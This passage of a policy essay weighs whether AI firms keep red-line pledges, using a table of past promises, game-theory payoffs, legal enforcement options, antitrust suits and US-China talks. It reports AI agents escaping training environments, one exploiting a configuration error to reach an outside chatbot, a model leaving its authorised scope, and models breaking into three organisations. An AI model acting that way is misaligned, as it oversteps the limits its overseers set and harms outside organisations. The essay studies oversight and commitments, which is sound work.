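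The NIH guidelines for biology were specific, and other people could check whether researchers followed them. Following them delayed some research but rarely threatened anyone's livelihood, and rivals had to accept the same delay. AI developers have no equivalent of the NIH, since most of their money comes from investors and customers who want them to go faster. Even in biology, the guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money, though most chose to follow them.

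### What separated the promises that held

| Promise | Wording | Who could check | Cost of keeping it | Result by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, weapons and surveillance | Vague except on weapons | Google, and staff in part | Rose with military demand | Dropped after almost seven years |
| IBM, face recognition | Depended on "general-purpose" | Anyone with public contract records | Low | Wording kept, meaning disputed |
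| Amazon, face recognition | Clear but narrow | Anyone with public contract records | Low | Apparently kept |
| Microsoft, face recognition | Clear but narrow | Anyone with public contract records | Low | Apparently kept |
| OpenAI, military use | Clear and broad | Mostly OpenAI | Rose with military demand | Dropped |
| Anthropic, pause | Clear trigger, unfinished safeguards | Mostly Anthropic | Potentially very high | Dropped without a public test |
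| Anthropic, two military limits | Clear and narrow | Anyone could see the refusal, but only the Department could see the use | High | Kept so far |

The cost of keeping a promise fits the results better than the clarity of its wording. The two promises that have survived longest cost their companies very little, while the three that companies dropped had become expensive or looked likely to. OpenAI's ban had the plainest wording of all, and the company still dropped it.

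Anthropic's refusal in 2026 is the exception, since it has lasted despite serious consequences for the company. One likely reason is that the refusal was narrow. Anthropic had already conceded most of what the Department wanted and was defending two limits it considered essential. The other likely reason is that giving in would have been obvious. Hegseth had set a deadline and newspapers were covering the talks, so Anthropic's staff and customers would have known at once. People outside Anthropic could not have been as sure when its old promise to pause should have taken effect.

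Keeping a promise not to sell is also different from keeping a promise not to build. To refuse the Department, Amodei only had to decline to sign a contract. To keep a promise not to build self-improving systems, Microsoft would have to turn down useful projects over several years, mostly in private, while each one seemed a small step beyond the last. In this respect, a red line on autonomy looks more like Google's list or Anthropic's pause than a refusal to sell to the police. Limits on what a customer's agent may spend or copy are closer to the face recognition promises, because customers would notice if the limits were removed.

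Seven cases can't support a stronger conclusion. Five questions with two possible answers each would give 32 combinations, and seven cases could cover at most seven of them, so many explanations would fit equally well. Three of the seven promises have held, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 82% even if the cases were a random sample. The sample is far from random, since Amazon and Microsoft acted a day apart in response to the same events and Anthropic accounts for two cases. Reporters rarely write about companies that quietly keep their word, which makes promises look weaker than they are. But companies may mostly promise what they expect to be easy to keep, which would make promises look stronger.

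### Whether changing a promise is the same as breaking it

A company can reasonably reply that revising a promise in public is better than keeping one that no longer fits. When Anthropic promised to pause, models could do far less, and it had to guess which safeguards would be possible. If it had come to think that it wouldn't stop, leaving the promise in place would have misled governments and the public. An open revision lets people compare the old text with the new and object. A company that expected only blame for changing its mind might also make no promises at all.

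The Asilomar rules are an example of a good revision. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1978, and critics could see why, because experiments had shown that most of the work was safer than biologists had feared. Google's reason in 2025 was international competition, and Anthropic's in 2026 was mostly that stopping alone would not help. Neither company claimed that the original danger had shrunk. Their reasons may still be good, but they concern the disadvantages of keeping the promise, which usually grow just when the promise starts to matter.

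Whether a company gives notice of a revision also matters. Anthropic announced and explained its change, while OpenAI removed wording and left readers to discover it. Neither asked for outside comment before its change took effect. A company could promise to announce any weakening of a red line 90 days in advance, along with its reasons and an outside reviewer's opinion. It could still change its mind, but employees, customers and regulators would have time to react.

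Microsoft said its promise on face recognition would end when Congress passed a national law. Suleyman's promise to Bloomberg would end when there was proof that the system was safe, but Microsoft itself would decide whether the proof was good enough.

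## Can one company hold a red line if its rivals do not?

Even if Microsoft judged the evidence honestly and stopped, a rival could still build the system. Suleyman concedes this in his November 2025 essay, where he describes a "collective action problem" in which less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. He thinks solving it will take coordination between companies and governments. The kind of coordination that would work depends on how much a company gains by crossing the line when others don't.

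### Two versions of the problem

Suppose companies A and B have each promised not to let AI build its successor without human approval and assistance. The table shows what each outcome is worth to A, in billions of dollars a year, after subtracting the harm A itself expects to suffer. The numbers are invented, and B faces the same ones.

| A's choice | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
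| Version 1: A keeps it | 3 | 0 |
| Version 1: A breaks it | 5 | 1 |
| Version 2: A keeps it | 3 | 0 |
| Version 2: A breaks it | 2 | 1 |

The versions differ only in what A gets by breaking the promise alone. In the first, it gets 5, because it wins B's customers while the danger falls mostly on other people. In the second, it gets 2, perhaps because A expects that the system would get out of control and that A would bear much of the damage.

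In the first version, A does better by breaking the promise whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both break it and get 1, although both would have got 3 by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the second version, which they call an assurance game, A prefers to keep the promise if B does and to break it if B does. If A thinks that B will keep its promise with probability *p*, A should keep its own when

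$$3p > 2p + (1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Checking helps a lot in this version. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will keep its promise, keeping its own is worth 1.2 on average and breaking it is worth 1.4, so A breaks it. If an auditor's report raises the chance to 90%, keeping is worth 2.7 and breaking 1.9. In the first version, the same report makes things slightly worse. It increases the advantage of breaking from 1.4 to 1.9, because a rival that holds back is easier to overtake.

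The first version needs penalties. A fine of 3 would reduce the value of breaking the promise alone from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 from keeping it. But a company that expects to escape detection half the time would count the fine as only 1.5, leaving 3.5, and would still break the promise. Checking therefore helps in this version too, but only if a company that fails the check is penalized.

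A company that sees a rival break its promise can also punish the rival by abandoning its own. This can sustain cooperation between companies that expect to compete for many years. It works badly for recursive self-improvement, because the first company to cross the line might get so far ahead that its rival's response no longer matters.

The second version also gets harder with more rivals. If A has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five do is 59%.

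### Which version companies are in

In their November 2026 proposal, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in the second version would say something like this. *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New Safety Body* (International Business Times, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had discussed an organisation that could help them coordinate on safety without any of them slowing down alone.

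Such statements are weak evidence because, in both versions, A is better off when B holds back, so A has a reason to call for restraint whatever it plans to do. Companies' actions when they stood to lose by holding back are better evidence.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Immediately after the July attack on Hugging Face, it halted the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It then paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the first incident had proved insufficient. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause,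 according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of agents attack its own training environments. After the summer, it had kept a few internet connections for tasks such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. In the same period, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By mid-November Microsoft was planning to offer customers a later model, GPT-6.2, so OpenAI had given up one release rather than a line of products.

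Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later postponed pretraining, and the postponement was still in force in early December.

Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but give no figure. The pause lasted eleven days, about 3% of a year. A leading company can probably absorb a delay that short, but a promise never to build something might lose it business for years.

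None of these decisions fulfilled an earlier commitment not to build something. OpenAI's August pause came closest, since it was partly a response to evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. All the decisions except Anthropic's postponement followed a break-in or a worrying test. After a public break-in, a company that carries on risks another one, along with lawsuits and angry customers, so stopping for a while can be in its own interest. The pauses show that companies will stop alone for weeks when carrying on looks dangerous to them, but they provide little evidence about whether a company would give up a profitable project that hadn't yet gone wrong.

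### What could make a pledge binding

Suleyman's promise to Bloomberg isn't a **contract**, because nobody gave Microsoft anything in return for it. Microsoft could write some of its limits into customer contracts, for instance by guaranteeing that its agents stop when their authorisation expires. A customer could sue, but usually only for its own losses, and would have no say over research that never became a product. Microsoft could also deposit money with a third party, which would pay it out if an auditor found a violation. In the first version of the table, which assumes a 50% chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $4 billion. American courts often refuse to enforce contract terms that merely punish, so lawyers would have to draft the deposit terms carefully.

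**Consumer-protection law** covers some broken promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose claims mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier FTC privacy order. If Microsoft advertised that its models always accept shutdown and knew that they didn't, the FTC would have a plausible case. The statement "If we can't align it we should not build it" is much harder to enforce because it is an opinion about what companies should do. A company can also avoid future deception by openly withdrawing a promise. The law may even discourage clear pledges, since vague ones are safer to make.

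Legislation can impose penalties on every competitor at once. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the capability thresholds in those frameworks some legal force, but companies can still revise them, and the law doesn't cover a red line that a company has stated only in interviews. A company that gained $2 billion a year by breaking its framework would have to expect 2,000 maximum fines a year to cancel out the gain. The European Union can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which for Microsoft would be more than $8 billion, based on its revenue of about $282 billion in the 2025 financial year. However, the EU rules may not cover systems used only inside a company.

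### Whether competitors may agree on a limit

Competition law could stop rivals from agreeing on a limit among themselves. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when the companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They claim that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

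If they are right, the law allows a pledge by one company, which is the hardest kind to keep, but threatens a joint pledge, which would solve the problem. Their case still looks difficult, because they have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that several executives praised the same essay.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for one. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers.

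Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a more welcoming response from Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. He promised to meet with any laboratory that had a concern, and pointed to a 2014 policy that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. Under that policy, OpenAI could probably warn Anthropic about a flaw that agents had used to escape. The policy is less reassuring about an agreement on how fast to develop models, which is closer to the agreements on output that competition law exists to prevent. The law firm Holland & Knight says in *AI Pacing Agreements* that existing protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements.

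Some of the four red lines would be easier to defend than others. Hardly any customer wants an agent that copies itself to a stranger's server, so a joint ban on unapproved copying would take little away from anyone. A joint limit on automated research would delay better products, and the companies would have to argue that the added safety was worth the delay. In *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Loupia (2026) notes that the EU fined carmakers that had agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. That agreement reduced a public benefit, while a limit on self-improvement would be meant to reduce a danger. Still, the case shows that regulators will examine agreements about technology as well as prices.

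Companies can lower the legal risk by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they adopt it. They could also ask Congress to impose the limit, which would remove the need for an agreement with their rivals.

### Washington and Beijing

An American law would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. Both governments say they want people to stay in control of AI. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the same city, Trump opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had called the idea of AI taking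 over the world a "HOAX".

China's government also objects to limits that American companies write. *China Daily*, a state newspaper quoted in Tom's Hardware's coverage of the lawsuit, compared Amodei's proposal to a club that drafts its rules before it announces the guest list. The complaint is fair, since Amodei openly hopes to widen the American lead.

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The clearest result so far is on military decisions that use AI. Bessent said after the meeting that the presidents had agreed humans should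 always be involved in them (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their governments have not announced any joint limit on what companies may build. The measures they have agreed on are the kind that help in the second version of the table, because a country that hears promptly about its rival's accidents has less reason to assume the worst. But an incident channel will not change the mind of a government that believes it would gain a decisive advantage by going first, and nobody has proposed a penalty that both governments would accept. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, which suggests that it still sees its lead as worth protecting.

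### Whether the promise is cheap for Microsoft

Critics can fairly say that Microsoft is giving up something it doesn't have. Its agreement with OpenAI long held back its work on the most advanced AI, and its own models still trail OpenAI's on perplexity. If Microsoft can't yet build a self-improving system, it gains nothing by breaking its promise, so keeping it isn't evidence of restraint. A company that is behind benefits if the leaders stop, because it has time to catch up. Microsoft would also profit if OpenAI crossed the line, since it sells OpenAI's models.

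One reply is that people agree on limits most easily before anyone has much to lose. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army was known to have used them in battle, partly because armies had built few plans around them. Companies also copy one another. Within a year of Anthropic's first frontier safety framework, most of its main rivals had promised to publish their own.

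Those examples helped because others could copy a definite text, whereas Suleyman has offered rivals only a phrase. Amodei and Altman had said similar things by November 2026, but the Hugging Face attack is at least as good an explanation for that as Suleyman's essay, so their statements may not mean that a norm is spreading.

Microsoft still has a good reason to act now, because it would give up little. It could define the systems it won't build, let an outside auditor decide whether it has built one, and deposit money that it would forfeit if the auditor found that it had. A company that doesn't expect to cross the line soon should find those terms easy to accept. If Microsoft waits until an MAI model can do most of the work of building the next one, its executives will know exactly how much they would give up by accepting the same terms.
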